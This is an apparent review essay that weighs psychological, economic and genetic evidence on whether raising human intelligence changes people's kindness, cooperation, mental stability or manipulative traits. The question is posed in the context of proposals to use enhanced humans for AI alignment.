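# Does making people more intelligent change their values, their stability or their pursuit of power?

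## The question and how it can be tested

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a person's mental ability above the level it would otherwise have reached. Some people who worry about advanced AI want to use cognitive enhancement to produce humans much cleverer than almost anyone alive. The enhanced humans could then solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value) or keep AI systems under control. The plan assumes that the world could trust them with AI because their motives would remain human.

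The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, that humans come "pre-aligned" and that modestly smarter ones would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. Its conditions are that the enhanced people should be visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence should rise only slowly, and they should work in a well-designed institution. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) argues that the same human nature is a reason for alarm, because people already want power, status and pleasure, some of them are good at scheming, and great power or wealth tends to make people worse.

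Part of this disagreement is about facts, and psychologists, geneticists and economists have collected many of the relevant ones, mostly for other purposes.

### What intelligence tests measure

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others, even when the tests look very different. General intelligence, or *g*, is the common factor behind that pattern, though nobody yet knows what causes it. As Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) recount in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found a general factor in every one. It accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's performance. The rest came from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skills specific to a single test, and error, which includes the effect of having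 a good day.

An IQ score estimates *g* by comparing a person with a representative sample of the same age and country. The mean is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a unit of spread, is 15 points. About 16% of people score above 115, one SD above the mean, and about 2% score above 130, two SDs above it. People keep roughly the same rank for life. Scores at age 11 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80. (A correlation, *r*, runs from -1 to +1 and shows how closely two measures go together; 0 means no linear relation.) IQ scores also predict exam results, performance at work and, less strongly, how long people live.

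Intelligence tests leave out most of what would make someone safe to trust, including self-control. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* reports a correlation of 0.29 between IQ and children's willingness to wait for a better sweet. Across 24 later studies, more intelligent people also tended to discount delayed rewards less (*r* = -0.23). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is only 5 to 8%. *The relationship between the development of response inhibition and intelligence* reports that self-control predicts criminal convictions even after accounting for intelligence.

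Kindness is even less closely tied to intelligence, or at least the link is harder to measure. Stanek and Ones (2023), who pooled thousands of correlations in *Of Anchors & Sails*, found that agreeableness had the fewest and smallest links to mental ability of the five broad personality traits. But this overall result hides a difference between two parts of agreeableness. Compassion correlates at 0.26 with general ability, while politeness tends to have a very slight negative correlation with ability. Scores on psychologists' tests of wisdom also rise only a little with intelligence.

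A high IQ score is some evidence of how well a person can pursue a goal, but little evidence of which goals the person has. This leaves open whether and how people's goals change when that ability increases.

### Values, stability and power

"Remaining human in their motives" is too loose to test as it stands. It covers at least three things that could come apart.

Values are what a person ultimately cares about, and especially whether that includes other people's welfare. Researchers can study values through prosocial behaviour (giving, cooperating, voting) and through measures of callous or manipulative personality. A lasting change in values is called value drift. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a strong advocate of enhancement, takes this risk seriously. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he rates it as much higher for brain emulation, which would rebuild a mind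 in software, than for methods that modify a normal human brain.

Mental stability, or freedom from serious psychiatric disorder, is a separate matter. An enhanced researcher could keep every kindly feeling and still become psychotic.

She could also stay sane and generous but decide that the world would do better under her direction. That is power-seeking, which means wanting and pursuing control over other people or resources, not merely obtaining it. Deary and colleagues note that cleverer children tend to rise above their parents' occupational status, but these children might do so because they are good at their jobs, without wanting power more than anyone else does. Counting how many chief executives have high IQs therefore can't show whether intelligence makes people want to be chief executives.

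### Ways of raising intelligence

How much any of this matters depends on how large the gain is, and the claimed gains differ enormously between methods.

Drugs, brain stimulation and brain–computer interfaces are the most familiar candidates for raising intelligence. Benson-Tilsen, who is looking for a method that makes geniuses, dismisses nearly all of them as too weak without giving a figure. For implants, he explains that current ones provide fewer than 10,000 connections, while a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million, and that today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record from.

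Each additional year of schooling raises IQ scores by roughly 1 to 5 points, according to a meta-analysis of 42 data sets covering over 600,000 people, cited in *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*. Something in the wider environment has also raised scores. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* found that scores on one test of acquired knowledge rose by about 2.3 points a decade between 1971 and 2007. These changes reached whole populations, but none of them would make an average person a genius.

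The large estimates of IQ gains come from genetics, and they are projections. Benson-Tilsen suggests an optimistic ceiling of 2 to 3 SD, or 30 to 45 points, for editing genes in adults' brain cells. Many cells would not receive the edits, and the developmental periods for much childhood learning would already have passed. He projects about 50 points for selecting or editing the genome before birth. This estimate starts from polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Existing scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35, which he rounds down to one third. Raising an embryo's score by 10 SD should therefore raise its IQ by a third as much, which is 3.3 SD, or about 50 points.

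No existing method raises anyone's IQ by 30 to 50 points. Benson-Tilsen aims higher still, for many people with an IQ of 205, which is 7 standard deviations above the mean. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* mentions scores in the 300s as a possible result of repeated embryo selection.

### Three kinds of evidence

The cheapest way to study intelligence and character is to compare people who already differ in intelligence. These studies can be huge, and they include some people of very high ability. But on their own they cannot show what would happen if a given person became more intelligent.

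Depression, for example, tends to go with lower scores on many mental tests, and Stanek and Ones offer several explanations. Depression may lower scores by draining the energy that thinking requires (reverse causation). Low ability may leave people prone to anxious and negative feelings. Or a third factor, such as malnutrition before birth, may affect the developing brain in ways that contribute to both (confounding). Raising intelligence would improve people's moods only if low ability is part of the cause, and the correlation alone can't show whether it is.

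The way participants are recruited can also bias the results. A survey of 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test, reported high rates of mood and developmental disorders. Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022) argue in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* that children often take IQ tests because a parent or teacher has noticed a behavioural problem. A society that recruits from people with test results will then contain too many intelligent people with problems, even if intelligence and such problems are unrelated in the population.

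Their own sample, the UK Biobank, is biased in the opposite direction, because its volunteers are healthier and live in less deprived areas than the average Briton. Williams and colleagues used census data to scale *g* to the whole population, and 6.2% of their participants then scored above 2 SD, compared with about 2% expected in a random sample. This corrects the scale for intelligence, but the sample still lacks people who were too ill to volunteer.

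Comparing twins or siblings removes some of the confounding. Brothers and sisters raised together share parents, a home and usually a neighbourhood, so none of those can explain why the cleverer one behaves differently. Sibling comparisons are useful in studies of DNA too, because of what Deary and colleagues describe as "genetic nurture", in which parents' genes, including those the child didn't inherit, affect the child through the home the parents make. A polygenic score that partly picks up genetic nurture will overstate the effect of changing the child's own genome. Sibling comparisons do not rule out reverse causation or the effects of something that happened to only one sibling, such as a head injury or a bad school.

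The best evidence comes from raising ability and seeing what else changes. A randomized drug trial does this directly. For schooling, researchers rely on natural experiments, in which a policy happens to vary how much schooling people get, roughly at random. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a good example from Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. The reform reached different areas at different times, essentially at random. Researchers compared over 100,000 men who had taken an IQ test on entering military service at 19, and estimated a gain of 3.7 points per extra year of schooling. School-entry dates provide another natural experiment. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* explains that two children born a few months apart can differ by a full year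 of schooling.

An extra year of school gives people better wages and more time with classmates and teachers, as well as higher test scores, so if it makes them more law-abiding, intelligence may not be the reason. The year may also improve particular skills without raising general intelligence (*g*).

Comparisons between people can include the highly intelligent, but they are weak evidence of what intelligence causes. Experiments are better at identifying causes, but the gains in intelligence they have produced are small. No study has made people vastly more intelligent and tracked whether their characters changed.

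### From a correlation to a prediction

It is still worth asking what a correlation would imply if one took it at face value. Measure both intelligence (*g*) and some trait (*T*), say willingness to cooperate, in SDs from the mean. The best straight-line prediction is

$$T = r \cdot g + \text{everything else}$$

If the correlation *r* is entirely causal and the relationship is linear, raising *g* by *k* SD without changing anything else moves the trait by *k* × *r* SD. A gain of 3 SD, or 45 IQ points, moves it by 3*r* SD.

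Suppose *r* is -0.05, a correlation so weak that most psychologists would ignore it. The enhanced group's average cooperation then falls by 0.15 SD, from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 44th. Few people would notice this in a colleague. The effect is larger at the extremes. If the spread stays the same, the share of the group who are as uncooperative as the bottom 2.3% of the population rises to 3.2%, an increase of about 40%. For a project that one bad member could wreck, this increase may matter more than the fall in the average.

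A stronger correlation predicts a substantial change. Compassion's correlation of 0.26 would give a gain of 0.78 SD, enough to move the average person to about the 78th percentile. This prediction assumes the whole correlation is causal. If half of it comes from confounding, the gain is half as big. Confounding can also hide an effect. A correlation near zero may combine a real harm from intelligence with a benefit from the comfortable homes in which many intelligent people grew up.

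### Where the arithmetic stops working

There is no good reason to believe the reassuringly small figure that the same formula gives for 7 SD, which is 7 × -0.05 = -0.35 SD.

The first difficulty is that very few people have extremely high intelligence. By Benson-Tilsen's figures, one person in a billion is 6 SD above the mean and one in a trillion is 7 SD above. If the bell curve holds that far out, perhaps eight people now alive are above 6 SD and probably nobody is above 7. No IQ test could reliably identify them, since test-makers set their scales on samples of ordinary size. Even a random sample as large as the one in the UK Biobank analysis, about 260,000 people, would contain only about eight people above 4 SD. An IQ of 300 would be more than 13 SD above the mean.

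So the line has to be extended far beyond the data, and even a very slight curve can make the prediction badly wrong. Suppose the true relation is *T* = -0.05*g* - 0.01*g*². At 2 SD the squared term contributes -0.04 SD, which a study of two or three thousand people could easily miss. At 7 SD it contributes -0.49, more than the linear term's -0.35, and the total is -0.84. If the squared term is positive instead, the total is +0.14, and the enhanced people are slightly *more* cooperative than average. Data from the ordinary range of intelligence might not distinguish these cases.

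There are biological reasons to expect the relationship between polygenic score and intelligence not to stay linear. Genetic variants that each do a little good in ordinary combinations may interact when thousands of them occur together. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* also notes that heavy selection on a measure weakens its link to the thing it stands for, so the embryos with the most extreme scores need not become the most capable adults, and may differ in ways nobody chose. Benson-Tilsen's 50-point projection is vulnerable to the same problems, because it uses the *k* × *r* formula with *r* = 1/3 and *k* = 10, and 10 SD is far beyond any living person's polygenic score.

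None of this is evidence that people at 7 SD would be dangerous, but it is a reason to doubt confident predictions about them, including that they would be kind. The more cautious proposals avoid some of the problem because they would raise intelligence slowly, and only to a step or two beyond Einstein, so each group of enhanced people would provide evidence about the next. With embryos, however, each step takes about twenty years, since the children have to grow up. Researchers could learn faster from editing adult brains, if it ever worked, because they could measure the same person's character before and after.

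## Cooperation and giving among more intelligent people

Economists have sorted people by intelligence and observed how they behave when they have a reason to cheat each other. They have also matched old intelligence test scores to government records of who gives money away and who votes. On average, more intelligent people cooperate, give and vote more. It is harder to tell whether they care more about others or only see more clearly how cooperation benefits them.

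### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016), students played a version in which each player earns 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator 12. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players who meet once will both defect and earn 25 each instead of 48.

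Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose that after every round there is a chance *d* that the same two people play another, so a match lasts 1/(1 - *d*) rounds on average. Suppose also that one player will cooperate until the other defects, and will then defect for the rest of the match. Someone facing this player can keep cooperating and earn 48 points a round, or can defect and get 50 points now and 25 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

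$$\frac{48}{1-d} \ge 50 + \frac{25d}{1-d}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 - *d* gives 48 ≥ 50 - 25*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.08. Even a completely selfish player should keep cooperating with this kind of partner if there is at least an 8% chance of another round.

That threshold applies only if the partner is willing to cooperate, and a player meeting a stranger can't count on that. With *d* = 0.75, the average match lasts four rounds. A conditional cooperator (someone who starts by cooperating and retaliates against defection) expects 192 points against another conditional cooperator and 87 against someone who always defects. A player who always defects expects 125 and 100. Compared with always defecting, conditional cooperation therefore earns 67 more points against a conditional cooperator and 13 fewer against a player who always defects. It has the higher expected score if more than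 about 16% of the people in the room are conditional cooperators. With *d* = 0.5, the average match lasts only two rounds, the gain shrinks to 21 points, the loss is still 13, and the necessary share rises to 38%. Proto and colleagues ran the experiment with both values of *d*.

### Students sorted by intelligence

The students, mostly from the University of Warwick, first took a Raven's test, in which they completed visual patterns. When they came back two days later, the experimenters put those who had scored above the median in one session and the rest in another. The experimenters did not explain the split, and of the roughly 100 students they later asked, only one or two guessed that it had to do with intelligence. In the *d* = 0.75 version, 66 people played in the higher-scoring sessions and 64 in the lower-scoring ones. They played for 30 to 45 minutes, changed partners at random after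 each match, and earned real money for their points.

The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups started out cooperating at about the same rate, but by the end the higher-scoring groups were cooperating 80 to 90% of the time and the lower-scoring groups about 40%. They had similar personality scores and cultural backgrounds, so those are unlikely to explain the gap.

Proto and colleagues trace most of the gap to mistakes, which they looked for in what players did right after both had cooperated. Defecting at that point gains a player two extra points at first but loses them many more later, and it isn't the best move under any of the strategies that people in the experiment seemed to be following. Players did it only about 2.5% of the time overall, but the less intelligent ones did it more often. This resembles what psychologists call "goal neglect", in which people know a rule, and can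 even recite it, but don't apply it.

Small differences in error rates can greatly reduce cooperation. Suppose each player defects by mistake 2% of the time in one group and 8% in another. In a four-round match that begins with mutual cooperation, the two players have six chances between them to slip, so about 89% of matches in the first group would have no defections, compared with about 61% in the second. Each defection also provokes retaliation and makes the victim warier of the next partner.

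Two results suggest that these defections were errors rather than greed. By the last five matches, members of the lower-scoring groups would each have earned about 36 points a round by cooperating conditionally and about 29 by always defecting, yet an estimated 44% of them always defected. They had less information than the experimenters, however, since they saw only their own matches. In a different game, the stag hunt, abandoning a successful partner loses points immediately as well as later, and there the higher- and lower-scoring groups cooperated equally well. Intelligence made a difference only in games where players had to give up a small gain now for a larger one later.

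The experiment with *d* = 0.5 is the most informative about motives. In most sessions, cooperation was low in both groups, whereas the higher-scoring players should have cooperated more if intelligent people simply liked cooperating. An estimated 60% of the higher-scoring players were constant defectors in the last five matches, as were 77% of the lower-scoring ones. These choices fit the 38% threshold closely. About 40% of the higher-scoring players were conditional cooperators, so cooperating and defecting paid almost exactly the same. In the lower-scoring groups only 23% were, and defecting paid better. The null result is somewhat uncertain, because cooperation rose in one of the four higher-scoring sessions, which Proto and colleagues set aside as an anomaly, but the other three are hard to reconcile with a general taste for cooperation.

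In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups were equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice.

Agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness, showed nearly the opposite pattern. When the experimenters sorted 114 other students by agreeableness, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, before players knew anything about each other. The difference then mostly faded as less agreeable players learned that cooperating benefited them. Intelligence instead affected whether players in this game could sustain cooperation.

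### When cleverer players meet less clever ones

Enhanced people would spend much of their time with people less intelligent than themselves, so mixed groups model their situation better than groups sorted by intelligence. In mixed sessions with 110 students at Warwick, cooperation rose among both the higher and the lower scorers, and their earnings converged. That convergence would be surprising if the higher scorers had been exploiting the others.

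*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) studied mixing in more detail with 214 people in Heidelberg, about half in sessions sorted by intelligence and half in mixed ones. Over the first 20 matches, people in the lower-scoring sessions cooperated about 22% less than those in the mixed sessions and earned 5.6 points less per round. People in the higher-scoring sessions cooperated about 10% more than those in the mixed sessions and earned 2.5 points more per round. Mixing therefore raised the earnings of the less intelligent by more than it lowered those of the more intelligent, and average earnings rose. The less intelligent players seem to have learned to cooperate from the others.

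The more intelligent players were also less likely to resume cooperating after a partner defected when they played in mixed groups than when they played among themselves. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players choose strategies but sometimes make mistakes in carrying them out. These errors disrupt cooperation between players who intend to cooperate, so cooperative strategies earn less, while constant defectors lose little. As errors become more common, harsher strategies do better and more people adopt them. This explanation doesn't require the more intelligent players to have disliked or looked down on anyone.

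*Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025) reports a close replication, large enough to have a 99% chance of detecting effects of the original size. Its main results matched those of the original study. Intelligence didn't predict cooperation in the first round, but more intelligent players were more likely to cooperate conditionally and made fewer errors.

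In all of these experiments, players did not know how intelligent their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told them, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. They also tested a game in which both players gain by coordinating but each prefers a different outcome. When the difference between the two payoffs was small, telling players about each other's intelligence disrupted coordination because the more intelligent ones tried to force the outcome they preferred. The gaps in ability were between ordinary volunteers. If a person had an IQ of 160, both she and the people she dealt with would know that she was more able than nearly all of them.

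### Giving, voting and cars in Sweden

*An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) avoids the small stakes and unusual samples of students in laboratory studies by using Swedish registers that cover 1.2 million people. Nearly all were men born between 1951 and 1979 who had taken an intelligence test at 18 or 19, when they enlisted for military service. More than 90% of the men in each year's cohort enlisted, so the sample is close to the whole male population of those ages. The economists then checked whether, decades later, the men had given at least 200 kronor (about $20) to a major charity between 2012 and 2015, whether they had voted in the 2009 European Parliament election, and whether anyone in their household had owned a car that ran on ethanol, gas, biodiesel or electricity.

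For each additional standard deviation of intelligence, men were 40% more likely to give to charity, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to have an eco-friendly car, according to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025). In the working-paper version, which has nearly identical figures, Elinder and Erixson report that men in the top score band were more than five times as likely to give as men in the bottom one, and that giving rose with every band in between. Giving showed no sign of levelling off, but the top band includes everyone with an IQ above 126, so the data can't show whether it does at higher scores.

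The men took the test long before the giving and voting that were studied, so those can't have raised their scores. Family background is a more serious worry, since the parents of clever children may also teach them to give and to vote, so the economists compared nearly 6,000 pairs of twin brothers. In the working paper, the twin with the higher score was still more likely to give, by 4.7 percentage points per SD, compared with 7.6 points when the same men were treated as unrelated. For voting, the estimate fell from 12.9 points to 4.8. Family background therefore seems to account for more than a third of the link with giving and nearly two thirds of the link with voting.

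The result for cars is weaker. It was barely significant among twins in the working paper, and Petrova (2026) reports in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* that it was no longer significant in the published version. Even the results for giving and voting don't prove a causal effect. Elinder and Erixson identified twins by their parents and quarter of birth, which doesn't separate identical twins from fraternal ones, and fraternal twins differ in many genes besides those that affect intelligence. But the giving and voting results are some of the best evidence available that raising intelligence might make people a little more public-spirited.

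### What the Swedish outcomes measure

Elinder and Erixson say that giving, voting and buying a green car are not "solely, or even mainly" prosocial, and that each has other explanations.

The link with intelligence hardly changed when the economists adjusted for income, even though a richer man can more easily spare 200 kronor or pay extra for a car. Education matters more, and Petrova reports that in the published version it explains part of the link, though most of it remains. Marriage and children explain little.

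It is harder to rule out that more intelligent people vote and give because they follow norms. Educated people in Sweden live among others who vote and give, and someone who votes because their peers do doesn't have to care much about other people. Comparing twins doesn't rule this out, because the more intelligent twin may end up with different friends and colleagues. People may also vote in their own interest.

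Another possibility is that intelligent people are better at getting things done. Vaccination is a useful example because it protects other people as well as oneself. *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving* (Elinder, 2019), a report on a larger research project, says that more intelligent Swedes got their COVID-19 vaccinations sooner, and that this was also true when twin brothers were compared. But the difference almost disappeared where the authorities booked people's appointments in advance. The less intelligent men were evidently willing to be vaccinated, or at least not unwilling enough to cancel, but had been slower to decide on it or arrange it. If some of the gap in charitable giving arises the same way, then greater intelligence makes people more likely to act on the goodwill they already have, without increasing it.

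The most direct evidence about goodwill is a survey of 581 of the men, who rated their own altruism from 0 to 10. Men who scored 1 SD higher in intelligence rated themselves 0.15 SD higher in altruism on average. If intelligence caused all of that difference and the relationship stayed linear, a gain of 45 IQ points would move the average person to about the 67th percentile of altruism. If half of the difference came from family background, as with the other outcomes, the gain would move them to about the 59th. Intelligent people may also be better at guessing what a researcher would like to hear.

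### Genes and helping

Polygenic scores are useful here because DNA is fixed before school or friends can influence a person, and because embryo selection would change these scores.

*Learning to give* (2026) compares siblings in a long-running American study, the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study. People with higher polygenic scores for education were more likely to give blood, donate to charity and volunteer. The score explained only about 2% of the differences in these formal kinds of helping, and much of the association disappeared after accounting for how much schooling people had received. The score had no clear association with informal helping.

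*Genes, Cognitive Skills, and Preferences* (Graeber, Maneein and Schröder, 2026) used a genetic score for cognitive ability itself in a German sample of about 2,500 people. A 1-SD higher score was associated with slightly more trust (0.09 SD) and slightly less desire to retaliate against unfair treatment (0.06 SD). People with higher scores also lent money and belongings to friends a little more often. The score had no robust link with altruism or helping, but it captures only about 11% of the variation in test results, so it would miss a modest effect of intelligence on altruism. The study also compares unrelated people, so some of the links it found could come from the homes their parents provided.

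Together, these two studies suggest that the Swedish results apply to a narrower range of behaviour. Intelligence, or the genes behind it, seems to be associated with trusting people and taking part in organised charitable activities, but there is much less evidence that it is associated with helping a neighbour. Schooling does not reliably lead to such help either, since a Swedish reform that lengthened compulsory education and added more civics did not make pupils more generous later in life.

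### Games people play once

Repeated games can't separate a kind player from a shrewd one, because both will cooperate. One-shot games come closer to separating them. In the dictator game, for instance, one player divides money with a stranger who has no say and whom they never meet again, so a purely strategic player keeps everything.

The results conflict. Elinder and Erixson list nine earlier studies of intelligence and generosity in similar games. More intelligent people were less generous in four and more generous in three, and there was no relationship in two. One of the four is *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* (Kanazawa and Fontaine, 2013). This count ignores how large and how careful each study was, so it doesn't show that more intelligent people are less generous. But the results are too mixed to claim confidently that they are kinder when they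 gain nothing by it.

Even the negative results can be read in more than one way. Some economists have suggested that people give in such games partly because they misjudge what it costs them. More intelligent players might then care about the stranger as much as anyone, but give less because they understand the rules better. This is plausible for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which takes some thought, but not for the dictator game, where there is hardly anything to misunderstand. An intelligent person who keeps more of the money there probably just wants it more. Both explanations are worrying for enhancement, since even if intelligent people care as much about strangers, clearer thinking would remove any generosity that depends on confusion.

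Results from a trust game point the other way. In a trust game, the first player can send money to the second, who can send some back. Burks and colleagues ran a game like this in 2009. As Proto and colleagues describe it, more intelligent players sent more money as first players, although a player who expects selfish partners should send nothing. As second players, they returned more to generous partners and less to stingy ones. The second player gains nothing by returning money, so this looks like a real preference for repaying kindness. It also depends on how the partner behaved, much like the strategies of the more intelligent students at Warwick.

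### Wanting and seeing

Elinder and Erixson collect several theories of why intelligence should make people more prosocial. The philosopher Peter Singer suggested that ethical reasoning is a by-product of a highly developed intelligence. Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that intelligent people better understand other people's needs and perspectives. If either is right, more intelligence could make someone care about more people, or care more about them. The other theories don't require any change in values. On these theories, intelligent people can afford to give because they can earn the money back more easily, or they give to advertise their abilities, or they are better at foreseeing that others will return the favour.

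Some evidence supports the first group. *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* (Tyshko, 2020) describes research in which empathy and a stronger moral identity (how central being a good person is to someone's self-image) accounted for the link between intelligence and helping. That fits the modest correlation between compassion and general ability. But these correlations can't establish that intelligence produces empathy, and understanding what people feel is as useful for manipulating them as for helping them.

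The repeated games support the second group much more firmly. The cleverer students began no more cooperative than the others, gave the same reasons for cooperating, and mostly stopped when the game was likely to end too soon for cooperation to benefit them. They better understood their own interests, which in this game happened to coincide with their partners'. That is still quite valuable, since most dealings in life are repeated and people who can pass up a two-point gain for the sake of later rounds are better colleagues. Garett Jones, comparing experiments at different American universities, found that cooperation rose by 5 to 8% for every 100 points on the average entrance-exam score.

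How far that benefit would carry over to much more intelligent people depends on the payoffs they face. The students could gain only two points by betraying a cooperative partner. Had the defector's payoff been 80 instead of 50, the same formula would give a threshold of 32/55, or 0.58, and the students who had an even chance of another round would have had no selfish reason to cooperate. The formula also assumes that the victim can retaliate. If the victim can't, because the other player is too far ahead to punish or too clever to catch, defecting earns 50 points every round against 48 for cooperating, and no value of *d* makes cooperation the better choice. Only concern for the other player would then give someone in that position a reason to cooperate, and the evidence for an effect of intelligence is weakest for that kind of concern.

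## Intelligence and manipulative or callous personality

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) describes two opposing theories of how intelligence relates to having very little concern for others. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that intelligent people are more likely to exploit others because they can do it well and more easily escape the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that people manipulate others because they aren't able enough to succeed by respectable means. Raising intelligence might produce more exploiters if the first hypothesis is right, but should produce fewer if the second is.

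### The dark triad and how psychologists measure it

In 2002 the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams gave the name "dark triad" to three overlapping personality traits, each of which people have to varying degrees. Narcissism combines grandiosity, a sense of entitlement and a strong desire for admiration. Machiavellianism is cold, strategic manipulation of people, with little regard for moral rules. Psychopathy combines callousness and deceit with impulsive, often criminal behaviour.

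Researchers usually measure narcissism and Machiavellianism with questionnaires, in which people rate how much they agree with statements about themselves and about how to treat others. One short questionnaire, the "Dirty Dozen", covers these two traits and psychopathy in 12 statements. Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*, caution that researchers have done less to validate the newer short scales.

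The Psychopathy Checklist is a better instrument for measuring psychopathy. A trained assessor interviews the person, usually also reads their records, and gives a score from 0 to 40. Researchers often count a score of 30 or more as psychopathy. According to Rodriguez et al. (2025), psychopaths make up less than 1% of the general population and 15 to 25% of prisoners.

The checklist has two parts. Factor 1 covers how a person treats and feels about others. It includes an interpersonal facet (superficial charm, grandiosity, manipulation) and an affective facet (lack of empathy and remorse). Factor 2 covers impulsive, thrill-seeking and antisocial conduct. A cold, charming person who plans carefully and stays out of trouble would score high on Factor 1 and low on Factor 2.

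### Three meta-analyses

O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 samples totaling 10,313 people, nearly all from the United States and Canada. The average correlations between intelligence and the three traits ranged from -0.05 to 0.03, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Neither hypothesis holds as a general rule, at least among the ordinary adults and students in these samples.

O'Boyle and colleagues had excluded prisoners and psychiatric patients, which left out many of the most psychopathic people. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) included both groups, as well as children. Its 94 studies had 46,784 participants. It also covered two related diagnoses: antisocial personality disorder, a lasting disregard for other people's rights, and conduct disorder, a similar pattern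 in children and teenagers.

| Trait or diagnosis | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy, total score | -0.07 |
| Factor 1 (interpersonal and affective) | 0.01 |
| Interpersonal facet alone | 0.14 |
| Affective facet alone | -0.16 |
| Factor 2 (impulsive and antisocial) | -0.09 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | -0.13 |
| Conduct disorder | -0.11 |

Intelligence accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in total psychopathy. The figure for Factor 1 may combine two opposite relationships, with more intelligent people being less callous but more charming and manipulative. The evidence for the second, more worrying relationship is weak. The correlation of 0.14 only just reached statistical significance and comes from a small number of studies. When Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues looked at verbal and non-verbal intelligence separately, neither had a significant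 link with the interpersonal facet.

*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) combined 143 studies. In data from about 34,000 people, intelligence correlated at -0.075 with psychopathy as a whole. The negative relationship was clearest for Factor 2, and the meta-analysis found no link with the interpersonal facet. Machiavellianism and narcissism each correlated with intelligence at about 0.02, neither significantly. The three meta-analyses share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent analyses would be.

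Nearly all of these studies measured intelligence and personality at the same time, so a chaotic life might have lowered some people's test scores. *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* (Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem with a study that tested the intelligence of boys from a working-class part of London at age 8 and assessed 292 of them for psychopathy at 48. The boys with higher scores became slightly less callous, impulsive and antisocial men, and their fathers' occupations did not explain this. Test scores were again not linked to charm and manipulativeness.

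The link with Factor 2 may arise partly because the checklist counts criminal behaviour. If two men are equally callous but one is clever enough to avoid arrest, he will probably score lower.

### Why the results vary so much

The average is near zero more because positive and negative results cancel out than because the studies all found nothing. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues estimate that 83% of the variation among the psychopathy results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. A rough calculation from that figure and the average sample size, about 330 people per correlation, suggests that the true correlations in different settings have a standard deviation of about 0.12 around the average of -0.07. More than a quarter of them would then be positive.

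Nobody has a good explanation for this spread. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that more intelligent women were less psychopathic (*r* = -0.19), while intelligence and psychopathy were almost unrelated in men. They advise against relying on this result until someone replicates it. O'Boyle and colleagues found that Machiavellianism correlated slightly positively with intelligence among students (*r* = 0.08) and slightly negatively among other adults (*r* = -0.04). Michels tested whether age, sex, country, type of sample or choice of test explained the spread, but most of it remained.

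O'Boyle and colleagues suspect that the link is stronger in some jobs, especially those where success depends on handling people well. If so, intelligent people may become manipulative mainly in jobs where manipulation helps them succeed, and the effect of enhancement would depend on which jobs the enhanced people held. This is a guess, though the averages don't rule it out.

The size of the average correlation is also in some doubt. Seven research teams sent Michels their raw data, covering 966 people. The correlation was around -0.1 in most of the data sets but -0.32 when they were combined. Michels suggests that each sample covered too narrow a range of people to reveal the full relationship. Alternatively, combining the data may have inflated the correlation by mixing groups that differed in both intelligence and psychopathy for unrelated reasons. This seems at least as likely, because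 Watts, Salekin and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopathy*, found no marked relationship among 1,257 undergraduates, and Michels notes that correcting for the narrow range of that sample made no real difference.

### Reading other people's feelings

Manipulating people may depend less on a high IQ than on a good sense of what they feel. Psychologists call this skill emotional intelligence, and Miao and colleagues pooled 38 studies of it. After correction for measurement error, emotional intelligence correlated at -0.29 with Machiavellianism, -0.17 with psychopathy and 0.02 with narcissism. For Machiavellianism and psychopathy, tests with right and wrong answers gave much the same results as questionnaires in which people rated their own skill. So people who are more inclined to manipulate others tend to be somewhat worse at understanding emotions. But some of this may be true by definition,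 because many researchers treat empathy as part of emotional intelligence and a lack of empathy as part of psychopathy.

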